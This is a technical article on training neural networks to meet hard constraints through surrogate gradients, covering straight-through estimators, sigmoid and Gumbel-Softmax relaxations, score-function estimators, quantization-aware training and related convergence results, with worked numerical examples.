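# What neural networks learn when hard constraints are trained through surrogate gradients

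## Hard constraints and the surrogates used to train them

A hard constraint is a requirement that a neural network or its output either meets or breaks, with no partial credit. For example, a loan classifier may have to accept at most one in ten applicants from some group, or each weight in a compressed network may have to take one of sixteen permitted values. Such constraints come up in fairness work, in fitting networks onto small chips and in the safety training of language models. They are all hard to train for because neural networks learn through many small improvements, and a network gets no credit for coming closer to meeting a hard constraint.

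The usual remedy is to replace the rule with a substitute during training. A *surrogate gradient* is an update direction used in place of a true gradient that is zero or undefined. A *surrogate objective* is a differentiable function that training minimises or bounds in place of the real loss or constraint. The two terms are not interchangeable, though explaining why takes some mathematics. For both, the most important measure is the *true violation rate*, the share of cases in which the network breaks the hard constraint when run as it will be used.

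### A rule with no slope

A company that plans to send a printed catalogue to 10% of its customers might train a classifier to pick them. Cotter, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints*, use this example for what they call a rate constraint, a limit on how often a classifier gives a certain answer on a certain set of people. Goh, Cotter and colleagues (2016), in *Satisfying Real-world Goals with Dataset Constraints*, had earlier put fairness goals into a similar form, as a required rate of positive predictions for a subpopulation. Turned into an upper limit for a group of N people, the rule reads:

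```
rate(θ) = (1/N) · Σᵢ 1[ s(xᵢ; θ) ≥ 0 ]   ≤   0.10
```

θ stands for the network's weights, s(xᵢ; θ) is the score the network gives person i, and 1[...] equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. A person with a score of zero or more gets in.

Gradient descent changes each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, a number that measures how badly the network is doing. Each step has a forward pass, which computes the outputs and the loss from the inputs, and a backward pass, which works back from the loss to each weight, multiplying the derivatives of the operations along the way. A threshold operation returns 1 when its input reaches a cut-off and 0 otherwise.

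If a group has 100 people and 15 of them score above zero, the rate is 15% and the rule fails. A small change to one weight might move every score by 0.001. Unless somebody's score was within 0.001 of zero, the same 15 people get in and the rate stays at 15%, so its derivative is zero. Where a score crosses zero, the rate jumps by one percentage point and has no derivative. The backward pass multiplies by the zero derivative, so the gradient from the rule is zero for every weight, whether the rate is 11% or 90%. Adding the rule to the loss as a penalty doesn't help, because the penalty is flat in the same places.

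A single rule of this kind can be satisfied easily by moving the threshold after training. *Implicit Rate-Constrained Optimization of Non-decomposable Objectives* (2021) points out that adjusting thresholds alone can bring such a rate to any feasible value, as long as the model gives no two training examples the same output. Cotter and colleagues agree that this works for matching a target rate, but argue that training with the constraint can produce a better classifier at that rate. Many other hard constraints have no threshold that can be adjusted after training.

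### The straight-through estimator

The bluntest fix leaves the forward pass alone and lies in the backward pass. The straight-through estimator (STE) applies the hard threshold as usual, then replaces its derivative with an invented one:

```
forward:    h   = 1 if a > 0, else 0
            L   = loss(h)
backward:   g_h = dL/dh
            g_a = g_h · m(a)       # the true factor here is 0
```

In the acceptance example, a is one person's score and h is the decision about that person. While too many people get in, dL/dh is positive and the update pushes scores down. The multiplier m(a) settles whose scores move. Four choices are common, each the derivative of some familiar function:

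| Variant | m(a) | Score −0.5 | Score 0.5 | Score 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 1 everywhere | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sigmoid | σ(a)·(1 − σ(a)) | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| ReLU | 1 if a > 0, else 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Clipped ReLU | 1 if 0 < a < 1, else 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The sigmoid σ(a) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ) is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. ReLU returns its input when positive and zero otherwise, and the clipped version also stops rising at 1. The identity lowers everyone's score, including the scores of people the classifier already rejects, while with clipped ReLU only people who were narrowly accepted affect the update. The choice can affect whether training works. In *Understanding Straight-Through Estimator in Training Activation Quantized Neural Nets*, Yin, Lyu and colleagues (2019) proved for one small network that the ReLU variants lead toward lower loss where the identity can fail.

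Yin and colleagues trace the idea to the perceptron, Frank Rosenblatt's single-layer learning machine of the 1950s, whose learning rule in effect treats the threshold as the identity. Geoffrey Hinton extended it to networks with several layers in an online lecture in 2012. Bengio, Léonard and Courville named the estimator in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (2013) and called it "clearly" biased. They stated without proof that its sign is right for a single layer but is not guaranteed to be right with more layers. They also tried the sigmoid variant, but got better results with the plain version.

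The name has since come to cover more than one method. *A Principled Bayesian Framework for Training Binary and Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) distinguishes a crude version, which replaces the derivative of a fixed threshold with a constant, from a version derived probabilistically, in which the unit is random and outputs 1 with a probability that depends on *a*. Anyone comparing results across papers has to check which version each experiment used.

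In practice an STE takes one line of code. Paulus, Geist and colleagues (2026), in *SoftJAX & SoftTorch*, a pair of software libraries for this purpose, write it as

```
f_STE(x) = stop(f(x)) + f_soft(x) − stop(f_soft(x))
```

where f is the hard function, f_soft is a smooth one, and stop() tells the software to treat its contents as a constant in the backward pass. Going forward, the two soft terms cancel and f remains. Going backward, only the middle term has a derivative.

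Paulus and colleagues also describe a problem in this line that they believe nobody had spelled out before. Suppose an applicant must pass two tests to be accepted, and the decision is the product of two thresholds, each with its own STE. By the product rule, the update for the first test is multiplied by the hard value of the second. If the applicant fails the second test, that value is zero and the first test gets no signal. If the applicant fails both, neither test gets a signal, and the flat region that the STE should have removed is back. They fix this by applying the estimator once, to the whole product.

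A small example shows how a surrogate derivative can give the wrong gradient. Suppose a random unit outputs h = 1 with probability σ(a) = 0.1 and h = 0 otherwise, and the loss is h itself. The average loss is σ(a), and its derivative with respect to a is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The sigmoid STE gives 1 × 0.09, which is correct. If the loss is written as h² instead, the problem is the same because h is only ever 0 or 1. But dL/dh is now 2h, which averages 0.2, so the STE gives 0.2 × 0.09 = 0.018 on average, a fifth of the correct value. The estimate depends on the shape of the loss between 0 and 1, even though h never takes those values. *Automatic Differentiation of Agent-Based Models* (Quera-Bofarull, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) states the general condition that the bias is small when the computation after the discrete step is close to linear, and can be large otherwise.

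### Relaxations

A relaxation changes the forward pass too. It replaces the hard function with a smooth version and trains on that. For the acceptance rule, a sigmoid takes the place of each threshold:

```
soft rate(θ) = (1/N) · Σᵢ σ( s(xᵢ; θ) / τ )   ≤   0.10
```

The temperature, or softness, τ controls how closely the sigmoid resembles a step. Replacing the step with a sigmoid is standard for rate constraints; *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses* (2021) does this for fairness rules, and *Implicit Rate-Constrained Optimization* does it for false negatives. Papers differ in how they define τ. Paulus and colleagues divide by τ, so a small τ means a sharp step, while *Implicit Rate-Constrained Optimization* multiplies by it, so a small τ means a gentle one.

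A small τ (in the dividing convention) brings the soft rate close to the hard rate but makes the gradient too small to be useful. If all 100 people have a score of −2, nobody gets in and the hard rate is 0%. At τ = 1 each person contributes σ(−2) ≈ 0.119, so the soft rate is 11.9% and training keeps pushing scores down even though the hard rate is already well within the limit. At τ = 0.5 the soft rate falls to 1.8%, but the slope for each person drops from 0.105 to 0.035. At τ = 0.1 the soft rate is practically zero and so is the slope, at about 0.00000002. Cotter and colleagues warn that relaxed constraints can over-constrain the model, as at τ = 1 here, or leave the original constraint unsatisfied.

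Many discrete decisions have more than two outcomes. A classifier might accept an applicant, refuse, or refer the case to a person. The standard relaxation for such a choice is Gumbel-Softmax, from Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*; another group published the same distribution at about the same time under the name "concrete". It starts from an exact way of drawing one of k options with probabilities π₁ to πₖ. Add an independent random number gᵢ to each log πᵢ, drawn from a particular bell-like distribution called the Gumbel distribution, and take the option with the largest total. Taking the largest is a hard step, so the relaxation puts a softmax there:

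```
gᵢ = −log(−log(uᵢ)),   uᵢ uniform between 0 and 1
yᵢ = exp((log πᵢ + gᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((log πⱼ + gⱼ)/τ)
```

The result is k positive numbers that add up to 1. If the three totals for an applicant are 1.0, 0.5 and 0, then at τ = 1 the result is 51% accept, 31% refuse and 19% refer. At τ = 0.1 it is 99.3% accept.

Jang and colleagues explain that at a low temperature τ, samples come close to discrete decisions, but the gradients vary a great deal from one draw to the next. Quera-Bofarull and colleagues showed this on a random walk, where a coin with bias p decides each step and the exact gradient is known. At τ = 0.1, single estimates varied widely, though their average was close to the exact value. Single estimates agreed with each other at τ = 1, but their average drifted further from the exact value with each step of the walk. A setting of 0.5 did well on both bias and variance. Jang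 and colleagues usually start with a high temperature and lower it during training. In one experiment they lowered τ exponentially, with a floor of 0.5, while on another task a constant τ = 1 was good enough.

A program that expects one decision can't use a mixture of 51% accept and 31% refuse. For such programs, Jang and colleagues offer a straight-through variant, which sends the single largest option forward and uses the derivative of the soft version on the way back. *Beyond ReinMax* (2026) reports the same trade-off for this variant, with low bias and high variance at small τ. In *Improving Discrete Optimisation Via Decoupled Straight-Through Estimator*, Shah, Yan and colleagues (2026) argue that a single temperature controls such estimators poorly, because the randomness of the forward pass and the spread of the backward signal are separate. They gave each its own temperature. On a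 network of binary units that classified pictures of clothing, the best pair was 0.1 forward and 0.7 backward, far from the equal temperatures that the ordinary softmax version of the STE requires.

### The score-function estimator

The remaining method needs no derivative of the rule whatsoever. It makes the decisions random, tries them out, and raises the probability of decisions that happened to go with a low loss. The name REINFORCE, from Ronald Williams's paper of 1992, refers to the same thing. For a decision z with probability p(z; θ) and loss L(z):

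```
gradient of E[L(z)]  =  E[ L(z) · gradient of log p(z; θ) ]
```

The derivative on the right acts only on the probability, which is smooth in the weights. The loss enters as a plain number, so it can be a count, a yes-or-no test or the output of a program that can't be differentiated. For a unit that outputs h = 1 with probability σ(a), the estimate from one draw is (h − σ(a)) · L. Bengio and colleagues prove that the average of this estimate is the true derivative of the average loss. The estimate is (1 − σ(a)) · L(1) with probability σ(a) and −σ(a) · L(0) otherwise, so its average is σ(a)(1 − σ(a)) · (L(1) − L(0)), which is that derivative.

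In the small case above, with σ(a) = 0.1, the estimate is 0.9 one time in ten and 0 otherwise. It averages 0.09 whether the loss is written as h or h². But the estimate is noisy. Adding 10 to every loss doesn't change which decision is better, yet the estimate becomes 9.9 one time in ten and −1.0 otherwise. The average is still 0.09, but the gap between the two values is now more than a hundred times that. Subtracting a baseline, such as a running average of the loss, removes much of this noise without changing the average. It can't remove all of it, and Jang and colleagues note that the variance grows in proportion to the number of dimensions of the sample.

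The acceptance rule shows another limit. If each of the 100 people gets in with probability σ(score), and L = 1 whenever more than ten get in, all 100 estimates use the same L, so each includes noise from the other 99 decisions. If the current network breaks the rule in practically every draw, L is almost always 1 and the estimates average to nearly zero. The estimates are unbiased, and the true gradient is nearly zero there because the probability of breaking the rule is almost flat. A graded loss, such as the number of people above the limit, works better, though it is already a step towards partial credit.

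The estimator is unbiased for a network that decides at random. Many networks do this in training but apply a fixed cut-off in use, and the guarantee does not cover the network with the cut-off. Quera-Bofarull and colleagues describe a newer alternative, stochastic derivatives, which tracks the rare events where a tiny change in a parameter flips a discrete outcome. This method is also unbiased, but its practical version can have substantial variance too.

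### Choosing a method

Wu (2022), in *Learning with Latent Structures in Natural Language Processing*, divides the field into surrogate gradients, continuous relaxation and sampling, and classifies Gumbel-Softmax as sampling. The table below treats Gumbel-Softmax as a relaxation because its gradient comes from one.

| Method | Forward pass | Bias | Noise | What must be differentiable | When to choose it |
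|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STE | Hard | Biased, least when later steps are near-linear | Low | The loss, at the hard values | The network has to run in its hard form during training |
| Sigmoid relaxation | Soft | None for the soft objective, biased for the hard one | No added noise | The loss, at in-between values | Scores are continuous and an objective to inspect is worth having |
| Gumbel-Softmax | Soft, random | None for the soft objective, biased for the hard one | High at low temperature | The loss, on mixtures of options | A choice among several options, and later steps accept mixtures |
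| Straight-through Gumbel-Softmax | Hard, random | Biased | High at low temperature | The loss, at single options | As above, but later steps need one definite option |
| Score-function estimator | Hard, random | None for the average loss of the random network | High | Only the probability of each decision | The rule is a black box and trials are cheap |

The entries on bias for Gumbel-Softmax, and on where the loss needs a derivative, follow *Rao-Blackwellizing the Straight-Through Gumbel-Softmax Gradient Estimator* (2020).

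In small experiments, the unbiased method often hasn't performed best. Bengio and colleagues trained a digit classifier in which 2,000 binary gates switched parts of the network on and off. With the STE, it misclassified 1.39% of test images, compared with 1.89% with the unbiased estimator and 1.60% for an ordinary network with noise-free ReLU gates. The unbiased version also needed a learning rate a hundred times smaller for the gates than for the rest of the network.

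Jang and colleagues ran a broader comparison on handwritten digits and tuned the learning rate separately for each estimator. When networks with ten-way discrete units predicted the lower half of a digit from the upper half, the score-function estimator reached a loss of 73.1 (lower is better), the STE 61.8, straight-through Gumbel-Softmax 59.7 and plain Gumbel-Softmax 59.0. On a generative model with binary units, the score-function estimator did better than the STE, at 112.2 against 116.0, and Gumbel-Softmax reached 105.0. Plain Gumbel-Softmax had the lowest loss in all four of their comparisons. It was evaluated with discrete decisions, so its lead didn't come from scoring a soft network. However, Jang and colleagues were testing a method they had invented, on one easy dataset. Their tests measured how well a network fits data, and none included a rule that the network's outputs could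 break.

A sigmoid relaxation is probably the sensible first choice for the acceptance rule. The scores are continuous, a hundred sigmoids take very little compute, and logging the hard rate beside the soft one takes one more line of code. If a simulator gives meaningless results for fractional decisions such as 0.6, it requires an STE or a sampling method instead.

### What the updates descend

A relaxation has a surrogate objective, the soft rate, which is an ordinary function of the weights, so gradient descent on it follows its true gradient. An engineer can plot the soft rate, check that training lowers it, use it to compare two networks, and measure how far it is from the hard rate on the same people. The score-function estimator also has an objective, the average hard loss of the random network, but each step follows that objective's gradient only noisily.

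An STE generally has none. Yin and colleagues call its output a "coarse gradient" and remark that it is "generally not the gradient of any function". Two weights are enough to see why. Let the output be y = v · H(w), where H is the threshold, and use the identity variant. The backward pass gives H(w) as the derivative with respect to v, which is correct, and v as the derivative with respect to w, which is invented. Start at v = 0, w = 1, walk around a square, and add up the changes in y that these derivatives predict:

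```
raise v from 0 to 1  (w = 1):   +1
raise w from 1 to 2  (v = 1):   +1
lower v from 1 to 0  (w = 2):   −1
lower w from 2 to 1  (v = 0):    0
                        total:  +1
```

Because the walk ends where it began, the changes in any actual function along it would have totaled zero. No function of v and w therefore has these two derivatives, so the updates cannot be gradient descent on any function.

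Gygax and Zenke (2024), in *Elucidating the theoretical underpinnings of surrogate gradient learning in spiking neural networks*, ran this test numerically on spiking networks, whose units emit all-or-nothing pulses and which rely heavily on surrogate gradients. They moved the weights of a small network with two hidden layers around a circle and summed the surrogate derivatives along the way. The total was not zero, even with finer steps, whereas the true derivatives of a smooth version of the same network did sum to zero. They found that the problem arises when layers are stacked. For a single unit, the surrogate derivative is the true derivative of a function, namely the average output of a suitably noisy unit.

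*Surrogate Gradient Learning in Spiking Neural Networks* (2019) seems to contradict this by describing the surrogate gradient as the gradient of a "virtual" surrogate loss. It plots that loss by adding up surrogate gradients along a line between two settings of the weights. This always works along a single line, because there is only one route between two points on it. In a space with more than one direction, different routes give different totals, so the virtual loss has no definite value. It is helpful only as a picture of one path through training.

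With a relaxation, the training curve shows the surrogate loss, not whether the network meets the hard constraint, which requires a separate measurement. With an STE, the forward pass is hard, so the training log records the real loss and acceptance rate on the training data. However, the updates aren't guaranteed to lower that loss or any other quantity. If training stalls, the engineer can't tell from the updates alone whether the network has reached a good solution or the invented derivatives have cancelled out.

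### Rules about a network's parts and rules about its behaviour

Much of the STE's practical success has been with constraints on a network's own components. Quantization-aware training, for example, aims to produce a network whose weights take only a few values, sixteen for 4-bit weights. Song, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe the usual method in *A Target-Centric Survey of Quantization-Aware Training*. The software keeps a full-precision master copy of every weight and uses a rounded version in each forward pass. In the backward pass, it treats the rounding as the identity inside the permitted range and as a constant outside it. Small updates accumulate in the master copy until they change the rounded value. Song, Zhao and colleagues list the STE as the most widely used method for this, but also describe its problems, including weights near a rounding boundary that flip back and forth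 between two values.

In this setting the network always satisfies the hard constraint, because it uses rounded weights in every forward pass, both during and after training. A poor surrogate gradient therefore harms only accuracy. If the engineer uses a relaxation instead, the finished network still has to be converted to rounded weights, and the resulting change in loss or accuracy is called the discretization gap.

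The architecture enforces 4-bit weights whatever the data, but it doesn't enforce a rule about behaviour, such as a required acceptance rate. An STE on the acceptance rule computes the hard rate correctly at every step, but that rate may still break the rule, for example by staying at 15% throughout training. The rate also depends on who applies, so a classifier that accepts 10% of the training group may accept 13% of next year's applicants. The STE's success in compressing networks shows that it can train accurate networks through hard steps, but is little evidence about whether a rule on the outputs will hold.

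The gated network of Bengio and colleagues had both kinds of rule. Each of its binary gates was 0 or 1 by construction. They also wanted each gate to be on only about 10% of the time, a rule about behaviour that they trained with a smooth penalty on the average gate probability. The penalty tended to hold the probabilities near 0.1. This satisfies the penalty perfectly but doesn't produce useful decisions, because a gate whose probability is always 0.1 never passes a cut-off of 0.5. Cutting at 0.5 therefore gave the wrong proportion of open gates, and they had to search for a cut-off that restored the 10%.

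### Surrogate exploitation

The opposite error, in which the relaxed constraint holds but the hard one is violated, is the dangerous one. Suppose 15 of the same 100 applicants have a score of 3 and the other 85 have a score of −5, with τ = 1. The soft rate is 14.9%, close to the hard rate of 15%, and training starts to push scores down. By the time the 15 higher scores have fallen to 0.5, each contributes 0.62 instead of 0.95, and the soft rate is 9.9%. The relaxed constraint now holds, so training stops pushing the scores down. But all 15 applicants still score above zero and get in, so the hard rate is still 15%.

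*Surrogate exploitation* is an outcome like this one, in which training improves or satisfies the surrogate while the hard constraint remains violated. The term does not imply intent by the network. Gradient descent lowered the soft rate in the most direct way, by changing scores without changing any decision. At τ = 0.1, the same final scores would give a soft rate of 14.9% and expose the violation, but a sharp sigmoid produces weak gradients. Counting the people admitted exposes the violation at any temperature.

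## When the surrogate gradient points the wrong way

Following a surrogate gradient can raise the loss it should lower, even for a single random unit. Suppose the unit outputs z = 1 with probability p and z = 0 otherwise, and the loss is (z − 0.45)². Since 0.45 is slightly closer to 0 than to 1, the expected loss is lowest when the unit always outputs 0.

```
expected loss  = p·(0.55)² + (1 − p)·(0.45)²  =  0.2025 + 0.10·p
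true gradient  = +0.10 at every p
STE gradient   = average of 2(z − 0.45)       =  2(p − 0.45)
```

The true gradient is positive everywhere, so gradient descent lowers p to 0, where the expected loss is 0.2025. The STE differentiates the loss at the sampled value and uses the result as the gradient for p. The average of this estimate has the wrong sign whenever p is below 0.45.

| p | Expected loss | True gradient | STE gradient |
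|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2125 | +0.10 | −0.70 |
| 0.45 | 0.2475 | +0.10 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.2525 | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.2925 | +0.10 | +0.90 |

If training starts at p = 0.1, the STE raises p to 0.45 and then, on average, stops. This increases the expected loss from 0.2125 to 0.2475. If training starts at p = 0.9, the STE lowers p to 0.45, which achieves only half of the possible reduction in expected loss.

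The cause is the same as with the loss h² earlier. The estimate depends on the shape of the loss between 0 and 1. At z = 0 the curve slopes down towards 0.45, which the unit can't output.

The gradient of the relaxed loss, (p − 0.45)², equals the STE's average gradient. This loss is zero at p = 0.45, so an engineer monitoring it would think training had succeeded when the STE was stuck. Replacing the random draw with a cut-off of 0.5 would work for this unit, since 0.45 rounds to 0. It wouldn't work for two such units with a loss of (z₁ + z₂ − 0.9)². If both start with the same p, both settle at 0.45 and round to 0, which gives a loss of 0.81. Switching on just one of them would give 0.01.

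### Which invented derivatives lower the loss

To prove that an STE works, one needs a setting simple enough for the true gradient to be known. Yin and colleagues used a network with one hidden layer of thresholds. Its input is a set of m patches, each a list of n numbers drawn from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. The network applies the same filter w to every patch, turns each result into 0 or 1, and adds these up with weights v:

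```
y    = Σⱼ vⱼ · 1[ zⱼ · w > 0 ]
loss = ½ (y − y*)²
```

The correct answer y* comes from a network of the same shape with fixed weights w* and v*, so a perfect solution exists. For any single input, the loss is flat in w. The average over all possible inputs, called the population loss, is smooth because turning w slightly changes the decision on only a small share of them. The population loss depends on w only through the angle θ between w and w*. With one patch and v = v*, for example, it equals v*²θ/(2π). Backpropagation through the thresholds can't produce its gradient, but the gradient can be derived by hand and compared with the "coarse" gradient that an STE gives.

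The comparison uses the inner product of the two gradients. If it is positive, the two point less than 90 degrees apart, and a small enough step against the coarse gradient lowers the population loss. For the filter w, Yin and colleagues obtained:

```
ReLU derivative:      sin(θ)·(v·v*)² / ( 2·(2π)^(3/2)·‖w‖ )
identity derivative:  sin(θ)·(v·v*)² / (   (2π)^(3/2)·‖w‖ )
```

Neither is ever negative, and the same holds for clipped ReLU. The identity's inner product is even twice as large as ReLU's, so the sign of the inner product gives no reason to avoid the identity. The trouble lies in the length of the step. With g for the coarse gradient, η for the learning rate and L for a bound on how quickly the true gradient changes, the part of each step that comes from w obeys

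```
change in loss  ≤  −η·(inner product)  +  (L/2)·η²·‖g‖²
```

Near a minimum, the inner product shrinks to zero. For the two ReLU variants, Yin and colleagues proved that ‖g‖² shrinks with it, so a small enough fixed learning rate lowers the loss at every step and training converges. With the identity, g does not shrink to zero near certain local minima, so the ‖g‖² term outweighs the inner-product term and the loss starts to rise.

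For example, with two patches and v* = (1, 0), the population loss has a local minimum where w points in the opposite direction to w* and v is (−1/3, 2/3), which minimizes the loss for that w. The loss there is 1/6. The coarse gradient for w from the identity surrogate still has a length of about 0.089 at this point, so w never comes to rest.

However, this is a bad minimum, so it would be good for training to leave it. At the best solution, with w = w* and v = v*, the formula for the identity gives zero, as it should. The theorem therefore shows that the identity can't settle at a poor solution where the ReLU variants might. It gives no direct reason to expect the identity to drive a network away from a good solution, and the evidence for that is experimental.

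Yin and colleagues trained image classifiers with full-precision weights and 2-bit or 4-bit activations, starting from trained full-precision networks. The table gives some of their validation accuracies, in percent, on digits from the MNIST dataset and on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

| Network | Bits | Identity | ReLU | Clipped ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
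| LeNet-5, digits | 2 | 98.49 | 99.24 | 99.23 |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 2 | 86.58 | 88.69 | 90.92 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 2 | 46.52 | 48.05 | 88.39 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 4 | 54.16 | 86.59 | 91.24 |

The choice of surrogate derivative hardly matters for the shallow digit network, but it determines whether ResNet-20 trains at all. A quantized activation has a top level, above which a larger input no longer changes the output. Clipped ReLU is also flat there, so its derivative is zero. The derivatives of the identity and plain ReLU are not zero there, so the gradient is computed as though a larger input would raise the output further. These errors probably build up as they pass back through more layers.

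The surrogate derivative enters only in the backward pass and doesn't change the loss surface, so a good solution found with one derivative is still good under another. Yin and colleagues took the two good 4-bit ResNet-20 networks, with training losses of 0.25 (ReLU) and 0.04 (clipped ReLU), and continued training them with the identity as the surrogate derivative at a tiny learning rate of 0.00001. In both cases the training loss and the validation error rose significantly within 20 epochs, or passes through the data. After 200 more epochs at normal learning rates, the networks ended up at a much worse solution. Training with the plain ReLU derivative also drifted away from good 2-bit solutions, though far more slowly.

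### How many examples an STE needs

The proof for the ReLU variants assumes an unlimited supply of data. Jeong, Xin and Yin (2025), in *Beyond Discreteness*, asked how many training examples are enough. They kept the Gaussian inputs and the hidden layer of thresholds, fixed v at its correct value, and made the filter binary as well, so that each of its n weights is either +1/√n or −1/√n. The training algorithm stores a real number x for each weight and uses only its sign:

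```
w = sign(x)/√n
x ← x − η·g(w)                  # g is the STE gradient
g(w) = c·(w − w*) + error       # error per weight: at most about √(n/N)
```

N is the number of examples and c is a positive constant. The third line, their central result, means that the surrogate gradient pushes every wrong weight towards its correct sign with a force proportional to 1/√n, and that a finite sample adds an error of order √(n/N) to this push. The ratio of error to push, ρ, is therefore proportional to n/√N, so N must grow as n² to keep ρ below a fixed level.

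When a weight has the correct sign, the push is zero and only the error moves its stored number x, so x can still cross zero. With a constant learning rate and ρ below 1/5, the push moves x back to the correct side in one step, and x then takes at least (1 − 2ρ)/ρ steps to cross again. If ρ = 0.1, that is at least eight steps, so in the long run each weight has the wrong sign at most one step in nine. Averaging the binary weights over the run and taking the sign of the average recovers the correct filter exactly.

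The last version of the filter is less reliable than the average, because all n weights have to be right at once. Jeong and colleagues could prove only that on the order of n⁴ examples are enough for this. For a filter with 100 weights, ignoring constants, that is 100 million examples, compared with 10,000 for the average. The gap is probably an artefact of the proof, because in simulations with 100 random problems per setting, both requirements grew roughly as n², though the last version needed more examples than the average.

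The Gaussian assumption mattered a lot. When Jeong and colleagues drew the inputs uniformly between 0 and 1, or as random zeros and ones, the algorithm seldom found the right filter, and more examples didn't help. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation notably improved the success rate. One likely reason is that inputs with a positive mean make the output of many threshold units nearly constant, so it carries hardly any information. For example, if seven of the nine weights in one of their filters are positive and two are negative, the sum for a patch of uniform inputs averages 0.83 with a standard deviation of 0.29, so the unit outputs 1 on almost every patch.

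They then trained a small convolutional network with binary weights and activations on handwritten digits. Training accuracy levelled off at around 30% without normalization, but reached about 96% when they normalized both the input and the features between the two convolutional layers. An engineer whose STE training has stalled can easily try normalizing the inputs to each threshold before looking for a better derivative.

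### Weights that never settle

When the training labels contain random errors, STE training can reach the correct binary filter and then leave it. At the correct filter, the STE gradient is an average of the label errors weighted by the inputs, which is practically never zero. The stored numbers therefore keep moving in a fixed direction until one crosses zero and its weight flips. The gradient then pushes the weight back, and the cycle repeats. Jeong and colleagues proved that with enough data the filter visits the optimum infinitely often, and that it also leaves infinitely often with a probability of roughly one half or more, a bound they consider conservative. They saw the same cycle in a simulation with 25 weights and 140 examples.

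They consider this constant flipping useful. If an algorithm discarded the stored numbers and rounded after each small step, the weights would never change, because no single step is large enough to flip one. But a network saved at an arbitrary moment may be one of the bad ones.

Weights can also oscillate without noise. Suppose a weight may be 0 or 1 and the loss is ½(w − 0.3)². The identity STE raises the stored number by 0.3η per step while the weight is 0, and lowers it by 0.7η per step while the weight is 1. The stored number therefore hovers around the rounding boundary, and the weight equals 1 for 30% of the time. Its average loss is 0.105, compared with 0.045 for a weight that stayed at 0. This is the same as the opening example, except that the 30% is a frequency over time instead of a probability. Lowering the learning rate makes the stored number's swings smaller but leaves the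 30% unchanged. Averaging the rounded weight over time and then rounding the average gives 0, the right answer.

*High-Dimensional Learning Dynamics of Quantized Models with Straight-Through Estimator* (Ichikawa, Kashiwamura and Sakata, 2025) derives an equation of motion with the same structure. The paper studies linear regression with quantized weights and quantized inputs, in the limit of very many inputs, where each weight follows a drift plus random noise. The drift is proportional to a constant multiple of the correct weight minus a constant multiple of the current rounded weight. It can be zero only if the rounded weight can take the exact value that makes these two terms equal. If that value falls between two permitted levels, the drift pushes the weight towards the rounding boundary between them from both sides.

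Their equations also predict the shape of the training curve. Error on new data stays on a long plateau, then drops sharply and levels off, and the length of the plateau depends on the range that the quantizer covers. With few bits, the error can go up and down on the way, which slows convergence. A flat curve therefore isn't enough to conclude that the surrogate gradient has failed, because the run may be on the plateau. Ichikawa and colleagues also found that quantization can keep training stable at some learning rates that would otherwise be too high. They studied a linear model, though, and it is uncertain how far the plateau carries over to deep networks.

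In larger networks, the evidence for oscillation is empirical. Jeong and colleagues cite earlier reports of it near the end of quantized training on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs. Yang and Aamodt (2025), in *Improving the Straight-Through Estimator with Zeroth-Order Information*, cite studies in which oscillation at rounding boundaries slowed convergence, and suspect that the oscillation comes partly from STE gradients that point in the wrong direction.

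### An exact gradient of a different loss

The updates of an STE are generally not the gradient of any function, but in special cases they are. *Stability and Generalization of Straight-Through Estimators for Training Two-Layer Quantized Neural Networks* (Ying, 2026) identifies one such case for the identity derivative. The network has m hidden thresholds, a fixed output layer in which each threshold counts for or against the positive class, and filters that all start at zero. Training uses the hinge loss, which penalises an example until its output reaches a set margin.

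Under these conditions, every filter remains a multiple of one shared vector u, however many hidden units there are. If the network is wide enough for any correct decision to clear the margin, u changes only when the network misclassifies an input or its output is tied. Each update adds η·y·x to u, where x is the input and y is its label, +1 or −1. This is the perceptron rule, which is exactly subgradient descent (gradient descent for functions with kinks) on the convex loss max(0, −y·u·x).

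Here the STE does descend a real function, a simpler loss that happens to agree with the STE along this one path. Ying stresses that this isn't the network's own loss. Because the trained network's decision depends only on the sign of u·x, even a network with a thousand hidden units ends up as a linear classifier.

This simplicity allows a guarantee about new data, which the other proofs don't provide. If inputs have length at most R and some linear classifier separates the classes with margin γ, then one pass through n examples gives an expected error rate of at most R²/(γ²n) for a randomly chosen version of the network. With R = 1, γ = 0.1 and 10,000 examples, the bound is 1%. This doesn't conflict with the identity's poor results in ResNet-20, because Ying trains one layer, and Yin and colleagues note that guarantees for the identity in single-layer problems don't extend to their network,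 where both layers are trained.

### How much the choice of derivative matters

Many quantization papers propose a custom derivative that follows the rounding function's staircase more closely than the identity does. In *Custom Gradient Estimators are Straight-Through Estimators in Disguise*, Schoenbauer, Moro and colleagues (2024) list fifteen examples and argue that most of this effort is wasted for weights.

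A quantized weight affects the loss only when its stored value crosses from one rounding bin into the next. A custom derivative changes how fast the stored value moves at each point inside the bin. Imagine a bin of width 1 where the derivative is 2 in one half and 0.5 in the other. Under a constant gradient, crossing the bin takes 0.5/2 + 0.5/0.5 = 1.25 times as long as with the identity. A plain STE with 0.8 times the learning rate crosses it in the same time. If the stored value also starts at the matching relative position, both networks flip the weight at the same moment, so they compute the same outputs and receive the same gradients afterwards. In general, for a bin of width Δ and a custom derivative q(s), the learning rate has to change by the factor

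```
α = Δ / ∫ ds/q(s)        # integral across one bin
```

Schoenbauer and colleagues prove that under plain gradient descent with a small learning rate, the two networks stay close if the derivative is smooth, bounded, always positive and the same in every bin. With Adam, an optimizer that rescales each update by the size of past gradients, they stay close without adjusting the learning rate or starting point.

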